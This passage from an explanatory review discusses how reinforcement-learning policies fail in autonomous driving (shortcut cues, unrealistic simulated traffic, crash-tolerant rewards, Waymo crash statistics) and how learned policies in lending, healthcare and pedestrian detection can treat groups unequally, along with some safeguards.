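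The car's own recent motion can mislead a policy in the same way. Suppose a recording contains 1,000 decisions, ten per second, and the driver brakes once for five seconds. A policy that always repeats the previous action would match the driver in 998 of the 1,000 decisions, missing only the moments when braking starts and stops. If it took control of a moving car, it would never brake. Gao and colleagues describe this shortcut, in which a policy extends the past path into the future, as common in imitation learning. MedDT, the sepsis policy that received each patient's earlier doses, may have had a similar problem.

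Training in a simulator exposes this shortcut, because a policy that never starts braking soon crashes and loses points. It also trains the policy to recover from the small errors that build up once it controls the car. But reinforcement learning can only remove a false cue if following it leads to a bad result in the simulator. If the cue is as reliable there as it was in the recordings, training won't teach the policy to stop using it.

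### Simulated road users who don't act like people

In Gao and colleagues' reconstructed scenes, the other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the policy does. If the policy brakes earlier than the original driver did, the car behind may hit it, although a real driver would have slowed down. One of the added training terms then pushes the policy to accelerate because the collision came from behind, so the policy could learn to avoid braking. It could also learn to rely on a gap that stayed open only because the recorded driver had let somebody else in. Waymo considers replayed traffic insufficient because the other road users don't react to the policy. Market replays cause the same problem for trading policies.

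Simulated traffic that follows simple rules reacts to the car being tested, but often strangely. In Waymax, a simulator based on Waymo's recordings, Gigaflow's policy collided in 187 of 44,097 scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed all 187 collisions and attributed 104 to the simulated traffic, which sometimes swerved into the car, and 78 to scenarios that began with a collision already under way. They found the policy at fault and the crash avoidable in only five.

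They were judging their own policy, but another result supports them. According to Sisask and colleagues, the human drivers' recorded paths produce a collision in 0.61 percent of Waymax scenarios, compared with 0.43 percent for Gigaflow's policy. The real drivers can't have crashed nearly that often. At rates this low, the benchmark mostly measures the simulator's faults and can't show which of two good policies is safer.

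Self-play has a different weakness. A policy trained only with copies of itself can learn rules that nobody else follows. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road, where a road marking required the side-road car to give way. None ended in a collision, but the main-road car gave way in 59 percent of them. When the researchers hid the markings from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one encounter, so it had apparently learned to negotiate without them.

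This works well as long as every car runs the same policy. A human driver on the main road expects the side-road car to wait, and may not brake in time if it pulls out. The Tartu policy had a related problem in CARLA. Its car sometimes tried to pass another vehicle despite oncoming traffic, and then it and the oncoming vehicle both stopped and did not move again.

*SPACeR* (2025) also warns that self-play policies may fail to coordinate safely with people, and uses a model of human driving to keep them closer to ordinary behaviour. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, found that 30 minutes of recorded human driving helped a great deal. Comparable imitation methods use 2,500 times as much data. The resulting policies coordinated with recorded human paths they had not seen in training. The test is encouraging but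 incomplete, because a recorded driver can't react to what the policy does.

Simulated cars can also differ from real ones. Sisask and colleagues found that their early policies took sharp bends at impossible speeds, and had to add a limit on tyre grip. They also varied how strongly each car responded to steering and acceleration, without giving the policy these values. Policies trained without this variation made no meaningful progress in CARLA, another simulator, where cars respond less directly to the controls. Since moving between two simulators is this difficult, moving to a real car will probably cause further problems.

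A simulator also has to produce the policy's inputs, and detailed images take much longer to compute than a list of objects. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between speed and realism. Earlier self-play research in driving used lists of nearby objects and lane positions, without the mistakes a real detection system makes.

### Events too rare to learn from

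A policy can't learn much about avoiding crashes from careful drivers' records, because they contain very few crashes. Driving for 2,000 hours at an average of 40 km/h covers 80,000 km. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite a rate of one crash per 24,800 km for human drivers in San Francisco, so an ordinary driver there would have about three crashes in that distance, and an expert probably fewer.

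Developers therefore focus training on informative moments. Gao and colleagues picked 4,305 risky scenes from their recordings for training and testing. Gigaflow discards up to 80 percent of its simulated experience, mostly uneventful driving whose outcome the value function already predicted well.

Neither method helps with an event that the simulator can't represent. Gigaflow's policy receives the positions of lanes, road edges, stop lines and traffic lights, and the size, position and speed of nearby road users. It can't distinguish a school bus with its stop sign out from any other stationary bus. More practice in the simulator would not change that, because the policy's inputs don't include whether the sign is out.

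### Rewards that tolerate crashes

Suppose a policy earns 1 point for every kilometre it drives and loses 100 for every crash, while a parked car earns nothing. If it crashes $p$ times per kilometre, its average reward per kilometre is

$$1 - 100p$$

This is positive whenever $p$ is below 0.01, so driving scores higher than staying parked if there is less than one crash per 100 km. A driver who crashed 200 times as often as human drivers in San Francisco would still score higher than one who stayed parked.

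The same reward can also favour the more dangerous of two drivers. In one hour, a cautious driver who covers 40 km and crashes once per 100,000 km earns an average of 39.96 points. A reckless one who covers 50 km and crashes once per 1,000 km earns 45, despite crashing 100 times as often per kilometre.

The crash penalty would have to be 24,800 points to put the break-even point at San Francisco's human crash rate. But a policy crashes constantly early in training, and with a penalty that large it may learn to stay parked.

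In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox and colleagues applied eight simple checks to published reward functions for driving policies and found flaws in nearly all those they could examine. One check was to calculate how often a policy could crash before its reward fell below that of not driving at all.

The Tartu reward would do badly on this check. The policy earned 0.25 points for each waypoint on its route, or about every five seconds. The penalty for hitting another vehicle at 36 km/h was at most 2 points, equal to the reward for eight waypoints, or about 40 seconds of driving. The total loss was somewhat higher, because a crash with the heaviest penalty also ended the drive and any further reward.

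However, a low penalty does little harm when the policy has nothing to gain from crashing. Sisask and colleagues gave each simulated driver a different penalty for hitting the edge of the road, from 0 to 1 before an adjustment for speed. Drivers with very low penalties hit the edge more often, but above 0.25 a higher penalty made no further difference. The size of a penalty matters more where risk saves time, for instance when a driver could squeeze through a tight gap. Pairs of vehicles in which both drivers had collision penalties below 0.1 made up 1 percent of all pairs but 8 percent of collisions.

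Defining an offence in a reward function can be harder than choosing its penalty. In the Tartu simulator, a policy lost points for crossing a stop line on red, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. The policy learned to drive around it through the oncoming lane. Sisask and colleagues attributed about 16 percent of a sample of 110 red-light violations in CARLA to this manoeuvre. They suggest adding a penalty for driving through the junction on red. As far as they can tell, Gigaflow used much the same reward, yet its policy hardly ever ran a red light. It is unclear why only one of the two policies exploited the loophole.

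The other 84 percent of violations came from a difference in definitions. The light had turned red after the car crossed the line but before it was fully inside the junction, which counts as an offence in CARLA but carried no penalty in training. Benchmarks also differ in how they penalize violations. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that CARLA penalizes running a red light almost as heavily as hitting a vehicle, while another benchmark, nuPlan, doesn't penalize it.

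The Tartu policy received no reward for letting pedestrians cross. When a pedestrian was waiting at a crosswalk, it stopped in 39 percent of 64 scenarios. When the pedestrian was already walking, it stopped in 14 percent, drove behind them in 71 percent and drove in front of them in the remaining 15 percent. Driving behind a pedestrian avoids a collision, so it solves the problem the researchers had set, but few pedestrians would want a car to do it.

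Adding a reward term for every missing courtesy can also cause problems. *CaRL* (2025) found that a standard training algorithm failed on a popular reward with many added terms when each update used more data. The paper instead proposes a reward for progress along the route, where an offence either ends the drive or reduces the score by a proportion. With this simpler reward, using more data per update improved the policy, which outperformed other reinforcement learning methods in CARLA by a wide margin. Under a proportional penalty, a policy can't make up for an offence by collecting many small rewards for staying in its lane.

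### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes a comparison between its cars and human drivers in the same cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
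| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

At these injury rates, Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had more than 1,000 over the same distance. Waymo counts its crashes, regardless of fault, from reports that US law requires. It takes the human figures from police records for the same areas, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

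Waymo also adjusts the human injury rate upward to account for crashes that people don't report to the police, which a federal estimate puts at 32 percent of injury crashes. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74 percent lower. The figure for serious injuries doesn't include any such correction.

The comparison covers only cities with hardly any snow, and it can't adjust for the time of day because the human mileage data don't include it. Its human drivers include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so it is a fair test of whether Waymo's cars are safer than the driving they replace, but not of whether they match an attentive driver.

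The reduction in injury crashes also varied by type. Intersection crashes were 96 percent below the human benchmark, but rear-end crashes were only 48 percent below it and made up almost half of the remaining injury crashes.

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read crash reports to decide which incidents an ordinary person would have reported to the police. This avoids guessing how many human crashes go unreported. They counted 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024, a rate 68 percent lower than that of human drivers (95 percent interval 60 to 75). The injury crash rate was 81 percent lower. Waymo's cars rarely hit the vehicle in front. Other drivers also hit them from behind less often than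 usual, but that difference was not quite statistically significant.

The judgements in this analysis are independent, but it relies on Waymo's own mileage figures and crash descriptions, which often contain redactions. Almost half the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Teoh and colleagues point out that crashing less often than people doesn't make a car "safe". In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president calls the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

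The two analyses disagree about San Francisco, where Waymo reports its largest reduction in injury crashes, 90 percent, but Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of only 35 percent in police-reportable crashes. Much of the disagreement comes from the human benchmark, which is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's analysis and 1.27 in Teoh and colleagues' analysis. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining difference is probably due to location, since Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets it serves, while Teoh and colleagues included the whole urban area. Waymo's weighting seems fairer, but its cars did better than even the lower benchmark, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco.

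### How many miles without a death?

Deaths are so rare that even a large fleet provides little evidence about them. Suppose fatal crashes happen at random at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per mile. The probability of driving $n$ miles without one is $e^{-\lambda n}$, which falls to 5 percent when $\lambda n$ is about 3. After $n$ miles without a fatal crash, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate is therefore

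$$\lambda < \frac{3}{n}$$

In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million miles. By the statistical rule of three, a fleet would have to drive three times that distance, about 136 million miles, without a fatal crash to show that its rate is lower than the human one. It would need about 750 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its rate is at least 82 percent lower, matching Waymo's figure for injuries.

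Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on their fatal crash rate is one per 17 million miles, which is 2.7 times the human rate. If Waymo's cars had the same fatal crash rate as human drivers, they would still have had about a one in three chance of driving those miles without a fatal crash.

After a single death, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74, and the fleet needs about 215 million miles to show that it beats human drivers. Waymo's 271 million miles exceed that, but its comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, so it can't settle whether the death rate is lower. The evidence for the combined category is much stronger, with about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

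The calculation also assumes that the policy stays the same. Driving 136 million miles at three million miles a week takes more than ten months, and a developer is likely to change the software several times in that period. Miles driven by older versions are evidence about the new one only to the extent that the versions drive alike.

### Failures that the crash rates miss

Waymo recently recalled thousands of cars and suspended its freeway service after some of them drove through construction zones at speed, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Its cars had also repeatedly failed to slow down or stop for school buses. In July 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, called on developers to stop their cars from getting in the way of emergency crews. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* quotes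 the transport department as calling a car that can't deal with these crews safely "a danger to the general public".

These failures hardly affect the published crash rates. A car that passes a stopped school bus adds to the crash rate only if it hits someone, and the comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways. A fleet can therefore be much safer than people on average and still be worse than a learner driver at a particular task.

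Cars running the same software are likely to repeat a mistake, such as misreading a construction zone, wherever the same conditions occur, whereas a human driver makes that mistake alone. One good correction can also fix the whole fleet. Claims Journal does not give the number of incidents per school bus or construction zone encountered, so readers cannot use its report to compare the cars' failure rate with that of human drivers.

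NHTSA plans to define what driverless cars must be able to do and to develop tests for those abilities. These tests would complement crash rates because they could measure how a car behaves around a school bus before a crash happens.

### Why public reports seldom identify the cause

None of these reports attributes a failure to reinforcement learning. When a car drives past a school bus, its cameras may have missed the flashing lights, the software may have recognised them and chosen the wrong action, or the map may have been out of date. Waymo also uses a separate system to check each planned path for collisions and traffic violations, so if the car follows a bad plan, that system has failed to catch it. According to Waymo, the checking system also uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, which makes it even harder to tell from outside which part failed.

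The public record of a fatal crash can contain little information. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two Teslas that stopped in live freeway lanes in October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona. Other vehicles hit them, and both drivers died. Tesla's reports to the regulator confirm that a driver assistance system was engaged and the cars were at 0 mph.

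The person at the wheel remained responsible for driving these cars. Tesla redacted the description of each crash, the software version and whether the system was operating where it was meant to, as confidential business information. The reports therefore don't show why the cars stopped. The software may have mistaken something for an obstacle or stopped because the driver didn't respond. Even unredacted reports might not have explained the stops, because the form covers what happened and not how the developer trained the software.

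Investigators with access to the car's data can learn much more. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. To blame reinforcement learning for a crash, investigators would have to show that the software had perceived the scene correctly and still chosen badly, then run the same scene with a version of the policy from before reinforcement learning.

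It is also hard to tell what caused the good results. Waymo's cars have lidar and detailed maps, and they avoid the risk of drunk driving, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the 82 percent reduction in injury crashes is due to reinforcement learning.

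## How does a learned policy come to treat groups of people unequally?

Unfair disparities can come from the past decisions in the records, the reward, the measurements or how many records each group has, and a policy that acts repeatedly can then widen them. Most documented cases involve older programs and prediction models, because few organisations have published audits of how a reinforcement learning policy treats different groups. These cases are still relevant because such a policy would learn from the same kinds of records.

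### Copying old decisions

In the 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London used a computer program to decide which applicants to interview. A staff member had written it to reproduce the choices of the human selectors, and its decisions matched theirs 90 to 95 percent of the time. In 1988, Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found that the program discriminated against women and people with non-European names. As many as 60 applicants a year may have been denied an interview because of it. The application form didn't ask about race, but the program used applicants' names and birthplaces to classify them as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian", and marked down the second group.

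Behavioural cloning trains a policy to copy recorded decisions, including unequal treatment. If doctors gave one group less pain relief than equally ill patients in other groups, the policy that matches the doctors best will do the same. A reward based on patients' outcomes can counteract this, but only if the records contain enough patients from that group who did get the treatment. Cautious algorithms lower the estimated value of actions that are rare in the records, so they can learn to withhold a treatment from a group because doctors rarely gave it.

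### A reward that measures spending

Many American health systems have used a commercial program to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. It ranked patients by the predicted cost of their care. Obermeyer and colleagues reported in 2019 that Black patients at the score for automatic enrollment had 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score.

The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. As a result, a very ill Black patient could get the same score as a healthier white one. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

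This program made predictions and did not use reinforcement learning, but a policy rewarded for reducing costs would have the same flaw. Repeated decisions could make the flaw worse. Zhao points out that giving a group fewer resources can make it appear to benefit less, which then seems to justify giving it even less. If a nurse has time for only one short call a month to patients in one district, their health may hardly improve, and the policy may learn that calling them has little value.

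### Measurements that are wrong more often for some people

A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a finger. In 2020, Sjoding and colleagues compared its readings with blood tests. When the device showed a fairly safe 92 to 96 percent, the true level was below 88 percent in 11.7 percent of cases for Black patients and 3.6 percent of cases for white patients. Wong and colleagues found a similar disparity in 2021 in data that included MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, the databases used in much of the research on learned treatment policies.

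If two patients have an oxygen reading of 94 percent, a policy gives them the same treatment, even if one reading is too high and that patient is dangerously short of oxygen. Treating people with the same recorded state alike therefore doesn't guarantee fairness. Adding more records doesn't help, because they contain the same error.

Similarly, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) prove in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* that a bank that underestimates a group's credit scores lends to too few people in that group, whether it simply maximises profit or must also approve both groups at the same rate.

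### Few records and a cautious lender

Blattner and Nelson showed in 2021 that American credit scores predict default less precisely for minority and low-income borrowers, mainly because their credit files contain less information. They estimated that equally precise scores would cut the disparity in mortgage approvals by about half.

Lack of precision can lead to refusals even when two groups are equally good at repaying. Suppose a lender approves a group only if it is confident that more than 85 percent of its members repay. It takes the lower end of the 95 percent interval,

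$$\hat{p} - 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the share of past borrowers who repaid and $n$ is their number. Group A has 2,000 past borrowers and group B has 40, and 90 percent of each group repaid.

| Group | Past borrowers | Share who repaid | Lower bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 90% | 88.7% | approve |
| B | 40 | 90% | 80.7% | refuse |
| B, with one more repayment | 40 | 92.5% | 84.3% | refuse |
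| B, with 100 more borrowers | 140 | 90% | 85.03% | approve |

The lender would refuse group B even if group B's record were slightly better than group A's. Once the lender stops lending to group B, it never collects the data that would show its mistake. Every loan to group A makes it more certain about group A. If the lender breaks even at a repayment rate of 85 percent, the 100 loans it did not make would probably have made money.

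The lender would never correct an estimate based on an unusually bad start, just as the trading programs never corrected their low estimates for large orders. This can happen even if the lender doesn't know anyone's group. A model that tends to refuse applicants with thin credit files will refuse a larger share of applicants from any group in which thin files are common.

### Why the lender's own check finds nothing

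A lending policy meets equal opportunity, a common test of fairness, if applicants who would repay have the same chance of approval in each group. Suppose each group has 100 such applicants, and the lender approves 80 from one group and 40 from the other, a true disparity of 40 percentage points. The lender can observe repayment only among people it approved, so in its own data the approval rate among applicants known to repay is 100 percent for both groups.

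Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that this check always gives a disparity of zero, whatever the true one is. A lender can instead use a model to guess whether the rejected applicants would have repaid, but errors in these guesses distort the result. If the lender wants to compare the share of people in each group who can repay, the measured difference $\tilde{\Delta}$ is related to the true one, $\Delta$, by

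$$\tilde{\Delta} = \Delta + r_1\epsilon_1 - r_0\epsilon_0$$

where $r$ is a group's rejection rate and $\epsilon$ is the model's average error on its rejected applicants. If the lender rejects half of a group and the model underestimates these people's repayment rate by 20 points, the whole group looks 10 points worse than it is. A policy trained to reduce the measured disparity could also learn to exploit these errors.

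To limit the distortion, Valdrighi and colleagues developed SELLF, a reinforcement learning method that gives some chance of approval to applicants it is uncertain about. They tested it in a simulated market where each lender starts with 1,000 units of money, earns 0.2 on a repaid loan and loses 0.8 on a default. Each loan also moves the borrower's credit score up or down by one point. POCAR, an earlier method, also penalises unfairness, but unless it is given data on rejected applicants, it can check for unfairness only among approved ones.

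| Method | True disparity in equal opportunity | Money at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0.38 | 1,625 |
| POCAR | 0.37 | 1,627 |
| POCAR, told who would repay | 0.05 | 1,157 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 1,246 |
| SELLF, always refusing the riskiest | 0.05 | 1,326 |

POCAR was hardly fairer than a policy trained only for profit, because its check couldn't detect the disparity. SELLF nearly eliminated the disparity, but its profit was 246 instead of 625, a loss of about 60 percent. The version that always refuses the riskiest applicants kept about half the profit. In a simulation of school admissions, where the aim was to bring both groups to the same exam pass rate, SELLF reduced the disparity only from 0.15 to 0.12, missing its target of 0.05.

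### Which kind of equality?

Even a lender that knew exactly who would repay would have to choose between definitions of fairness. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants in one group would repay, and 40 of 100 in another. If the lender approves exactly those who would repay, it satisfies equal opportunity, but it approves 80 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second. To approve 60 percent of each group, it has to refuse 20 people in the first group who would repay and lend to 20 in the second who would default.

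| Criterion | Requirement | Case for it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Equal approval rates | Easy to check, and doesn't rely on outcomes that past discrimination may have affected | Can push loans or treatment on people they harm |
| Equal opportunity | Equal approval rates among people who would succeed | Protects qualified people from refusal | Needs the unknown outcomes of rejected people, and ignores those who never apply |
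| Equal accuracy | Equal shares of correct decisions | No group suffers more mistakes | Counts a wrongful refusal the same as a wrongful approval |
| Rawlsian fairness | The best possible result for the worst-off group | Doesn't make one group worse off just to close a gap | May leave a large gap |
| Equal outcomes | Equal wealth or health later on | Concerns what matters most to people | Takes time to measure, and depends on much besides the policy |

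Kleinberg and colleagues, and separately Chouldechova, showed that if groups repay at different rates, an imperfect credit score normally can't both mean the same chance of repayment in every group and produce equal error rates across groups.

Zhao argues that no single measure can settle such disputes in healthcare, and that researchers should report several and explain their choice. Equal treatment rates are a poor goal when one group is ill more often, and making the groups equally healthy may require giving that group more treatment. Equal opportunity seems to fit better when a treatment is scarce and there is a clear test of who would benefit. When decisions are repeated, researchers also have to choose when to measure fairness, because a policy can meet a fairness criterion at every step and still widen the gap between groups.

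### How an equal lending rate can do harm

Liu and colleagues studied how a lending rule changes borrowers' later credit scores. They used 301,536 American scores from 2003 and assumed that repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. In one version, the bank earns 1 unit when a borrower repays and loses 4 when a borrower defaults.

| Chance of repayment | Bank's expected profit | Borrower's expected score change |
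|---|---|---|
| 60% | −1.00 | −15 |
| 75% | −0.25 | +19 |
| 85% | +0.25 | +41 |

The bank breaks even on a loan when the borrower has an 80 percent chance of repaying, while borrowers benefit on average when their chance is above 67 percent. A bank that cares only about profit therefore refuses some people whom a loan would help. A fairness rule that leads the bank to approve these people helps them, but if the bank also lends to people below 67 percent, those extra loans lower the borrowers' scores on average.

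Under demographic parity, the bank lent to so many Black applicants who were likely to default that their group's average score fell. White applicants made up 82 percent of the simulated population and Black applicants 18 percent, so the bank lost less by lending to more Black applicants than it would have by refusing profitable white ones. Equal opportunity caused no such fall and changed Black borrowers' scores about as much as maximizing profit alone did.

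When Liu and colleagues raised the bank's loss on each default from 4 units to 10, none of the rules lowered Black borrowers' average score, so the results don't show that demographic parity is harmful in general. In their model, equal opportunity can make the bank lend less to a disadvantaged group than it would if it sought only profit. The model covers only one round of loans, assumes that a refusal leaves the applicant's score unchanged, and treats the credit score as the measure of a borrower's welfare.

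A bank may be able to measure these effects instead of guessing them. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) presents a method, ELF, that uses data on what happened to people after earlier decisions, such as their savings rate two years later. With enough of these data, ELF can guarantee with high confidence that a new classifier meets a chosen limit on long-term harm. To collect the savings data, the bank has to wait two years and stay in contact with people it may have turned down.

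### When the fairer policy also earns more

A loan also gives the bank information and may improve the borrower's prospects. Suppose a repaid loan earns 1 unit and a default costs 5, so the bank breaks even on an applicant with an 83.3 percent chance of repaying. If she repays, her chance of repaying the next loan rises to 90 percent, which gives that loan an expected profit of 0.4 units. If she defaults, the bank refuses her next time. The first loan therefore breaks even on average and adds 0.833 × 0.4, or about 0.33 units, to the bank's expected future profit.

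Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, use this reasoning to show that a bank can give fairness less weight than would serve its own interests. They applied the same gains and losses to American credit scores, with borrowers' scores changing as in Liu and colleagues' model, except that a refusal now lowered the applicant's score by 50 points. They varied the weight on Rawlsian fairness from 0 to 1. For every weight below about 0.19, some higher weight benefited the bank or the worst-off group without harming the other. At 0.19, the minimum score for Black applicants fell from about 655 to 580, while the minimum for white applicants stayed the same.

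The result depends on the definition of fairness. When the goal was to close the gap in refusals, the bank also raised the minimum score for white applicants, which reached 700 at a weight of about 0.4. It lost so much profitable business that ignoring fairness gave it the best result.

These comparisons count refusals as the harm to applicants, so a policy can do well on them even if borrowers' credit scores fall. Valdrighi and colleagues show how misleading a measure can be, using an extreme case in which scores never rise and fall only after a default. When the bank judged itself by accuracy, giving fairness a little more weight seemed to help, but only because newly approved Black applicants defaulted and their scores dropped, so refusing them later counted as correct more often. The apparent improvement disappeared when the bank judged itself by profit.

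### When people stop applying

Fairness checks on applicants also miss people who have given up applying. In *Simulating Eutopia*, Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) built a lending simulator with 12,000 men and 12,000 women, based on American income data in which men start out richer. In the simulator, members of a group apply more often when the group is wealthier or has recently received more loans. The main policies used a form of reinforcement learning that accounts for how lending changes later applications.

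| Goal besides profit | Profit, millions | Final wealth gap | Men's wealth growth relative to women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.50 | 1,181 | 4.67 |
| Equal opportunity | 7.44 | 1,087 | 3.98 |
| Equal wealth | 4.91 | 47 | 1.05 |

The equal opportunity policy soon brought the groups' approval rates to within about one percentage point of each other. From then on, the fairness penalty had no effect and the policy optimized only for profit. Men applied four times as often as women and received four times as many loans per person. The share of women who received a loan in each period peaked at 5 to 7 percent under the equal opportunity goals and fell to 1.8 percent under this policy.

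The equal wealth policy kept countering the disparity because the groups' wealth kept diverging. It gave nearly everyone at least one loan, while policies with an equal opportunity goal left 15 to 26 percent of each group without any. It also earned about a third less than the policy with no fairness goal. Palit and colleagues call this cost modest, but most banks would probably consider it large.

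The simulator makes generous lending look safer than it is. A borrower who defaults in the simulator loses no wealth and is no less likely to repay later, so the harm that Liu and colleagues found can't occur there. Choosing the right outcome was also not enough, because an ordinary reinforcement learning method with the same goal of equal wealth overshot, and women's wealth grew about five times as fast as men's.

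### Fairness while the policy is still learning

All these comparisons look at trained policies, but the people whom a policy meets during training also deserve fair treatment. Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, propose that a program may never favour one action over another unless its long-term value is higher. With $Q^*$ as the best achievable value and $\pi(a \mid s)$ as the probability of choosing action $a$,

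$$Q^*(s,a) \ge Q^*(s,a') \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(a \mid s) \ge \pi(a' \mid s)$$

A program's actions might be to recruit from one population or another. Until it has strong evidence that one is better, it has to choose between them at random with equal probability. A lender without such evidence about groups A and B would have to give them equal chances.

The rule can make learning extremely slow. Imagine 20 states in a row, where one action moves a step forward and the other returns to the start. Every state gives a reward of 0.5, except the last, which may give 1. An ordinary program can check the last state's reward by moving forward 19 times. A fair program has no evidence yet that moving forward is better, so it must choose between the two actions with equal probability at every step, and it needs about a million steps on average to move forward 19 times in a row. Jabbari and colleagues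 prove that learning time under this rule can grow exponentially with the number of states.

Allowing the program to favour an action that is only slightly worse removes this dependence on the number of states. The learning time still grows exponentially with the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, and no algorithm can avoid that. With two actions, the exponential factor is about a thousand for $\gamma = 0.9$ and about $10^{30}$ for $\gamma = 0.99$.

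The definition also allows a firm to favour group A every time A is better but choose between the groups at random when B is better. And since "better" means a higher return for the firm, a policy can count as fair even if it ranks people last because earlier discrimination has made them less profitable.

### Pedestrians whom the car doesn't see

In driving, the best evidence of unequal treatment concerns perception, the part of the system that finds people in camera images, rather than the policy that decides how to respond to them. If perception fails to detect a child, the policy can't brake for that child.

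Brandão tested 24 leading pedestrian detectors in 2019 and found that all of them missed children more often than adults. Li and colleagues later tested eight newer detectors on street images and also found an age gap, of about 20 percentage points. A lack of examples may be part of the cause. Fernández Llorca and colleagues labelled more than 90,000 people in common driving datasets and found that children and wheelchair users were extremely rare. Children are also smaller, so more examples might not close the gap completely.

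The evidence on skin tone is less consistent. In 2019, Wilson and colleagues found that standard detectors were about five percentage points less accurate for pedestrians with darker skin, and that neither the time of day nor partly hidden pedestrians explained the gap. The first version of Li and colleagues' study reported a 7.5-point gap, but the summary of the revised version emphasises age and gives no figure for skin tone. Skin tone is hard to judge in small, badly lit images, and the datasets contain few people with dark skin, so each result depends on few labels.

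These researchers tested published detectors on camera images, not the systems in any company's cars. Detection by lidar should depend much less on skin tone, but a child is a small target for lidar too. Outsiders can't tell whether a deployed car is equally safe for everyone unless its developer publishes detection and braking results by group.

### Why "no significant difference" proves little

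Brandão's detectors also performed differently for men and women on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. As Zhao notes, a noisy result of this kind is not evidence that a system works equally well for both groups.

Suppose a treatment policy lowers the death rate from 40 to 30 percent in a large group but does nothing for a small one. A trial has 4,000 patients from the large group and 200 from the small one, and half of each group is treated under the policy. The benefit differs by 10 percentage points between the groups, but the trial's estimate of that difference has a standard error of about 7 points, so a conventional test would miss it about 70 percent of the time. The trial would need around 900 patients from the small group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

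Estimates from old records are often even less precise. The estimate for the OVISS vasopressin rule was very imprecise even across all the internal-validation patients, so a comparison between smaller groups of them could easily miss a serious disparity.

To show equal benefit, a developer has to decide beforehand how large a difference would be acceptable, then check that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. If the trial in the example estimated a difference of 5 points, the interval would run from about −9 to 19. That range is compatible with equal benefit, with no benefit for the small group, and with the policy increasing that group's death rate.

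## Which safeguards catch these failures, and how well do they work?

Most safeguards address only one kind of failure. A cap on doses prevents an overdose but can't reveal that the reward was wrong. A policy can pass every test on old records and still fail to help patients because nurses ignore its advice. Developers and deployers therefore need several safeguards, and researchers have tested most of them far less thoroughly than the learning algorithms.

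### Staying close to what experts do

A developer can reduce extrapolation error by letting the policy choose only actions that experts often take in the same situation. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (Matsson, Litman and Johansson, 2025) does this for rheumatoid arthritis and sepsis by fitting decision trees to doctors' choices. The trees group patients whom doctors treat alike. The simplest policy gives each patient the most common treatment in their group. A looser version chooses among the three most common treatments, in proportion to how often doctors use them.

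The arthritis data covered 1,565 patients and eight types of treatment, and the sepsis data covered 11,482 patients and 25 dose combinations. The table gives results estimated by weighted importance sampling and averaged over 50 random splits of each dataset. Higher values are better.

| Policy | Arthritis value | Effective sample size | Sepsis value | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
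| Most common treatment | 0.7 | 406 | 74.1 | 64 |
| Three most common | −0.5 | 639 | 75.1 | 629 |
| BCQ | −1.8 | 7.3 | 83.0 | 19.3 |
| CQL | −0.9 | 5.7 | 67.3 | 6.5 |
| Random treatment | 1.7 | 1.3 | 97.9 | 1.6 |
| Doctors | −1.1 | 779 | 71.6 | 2,297 |

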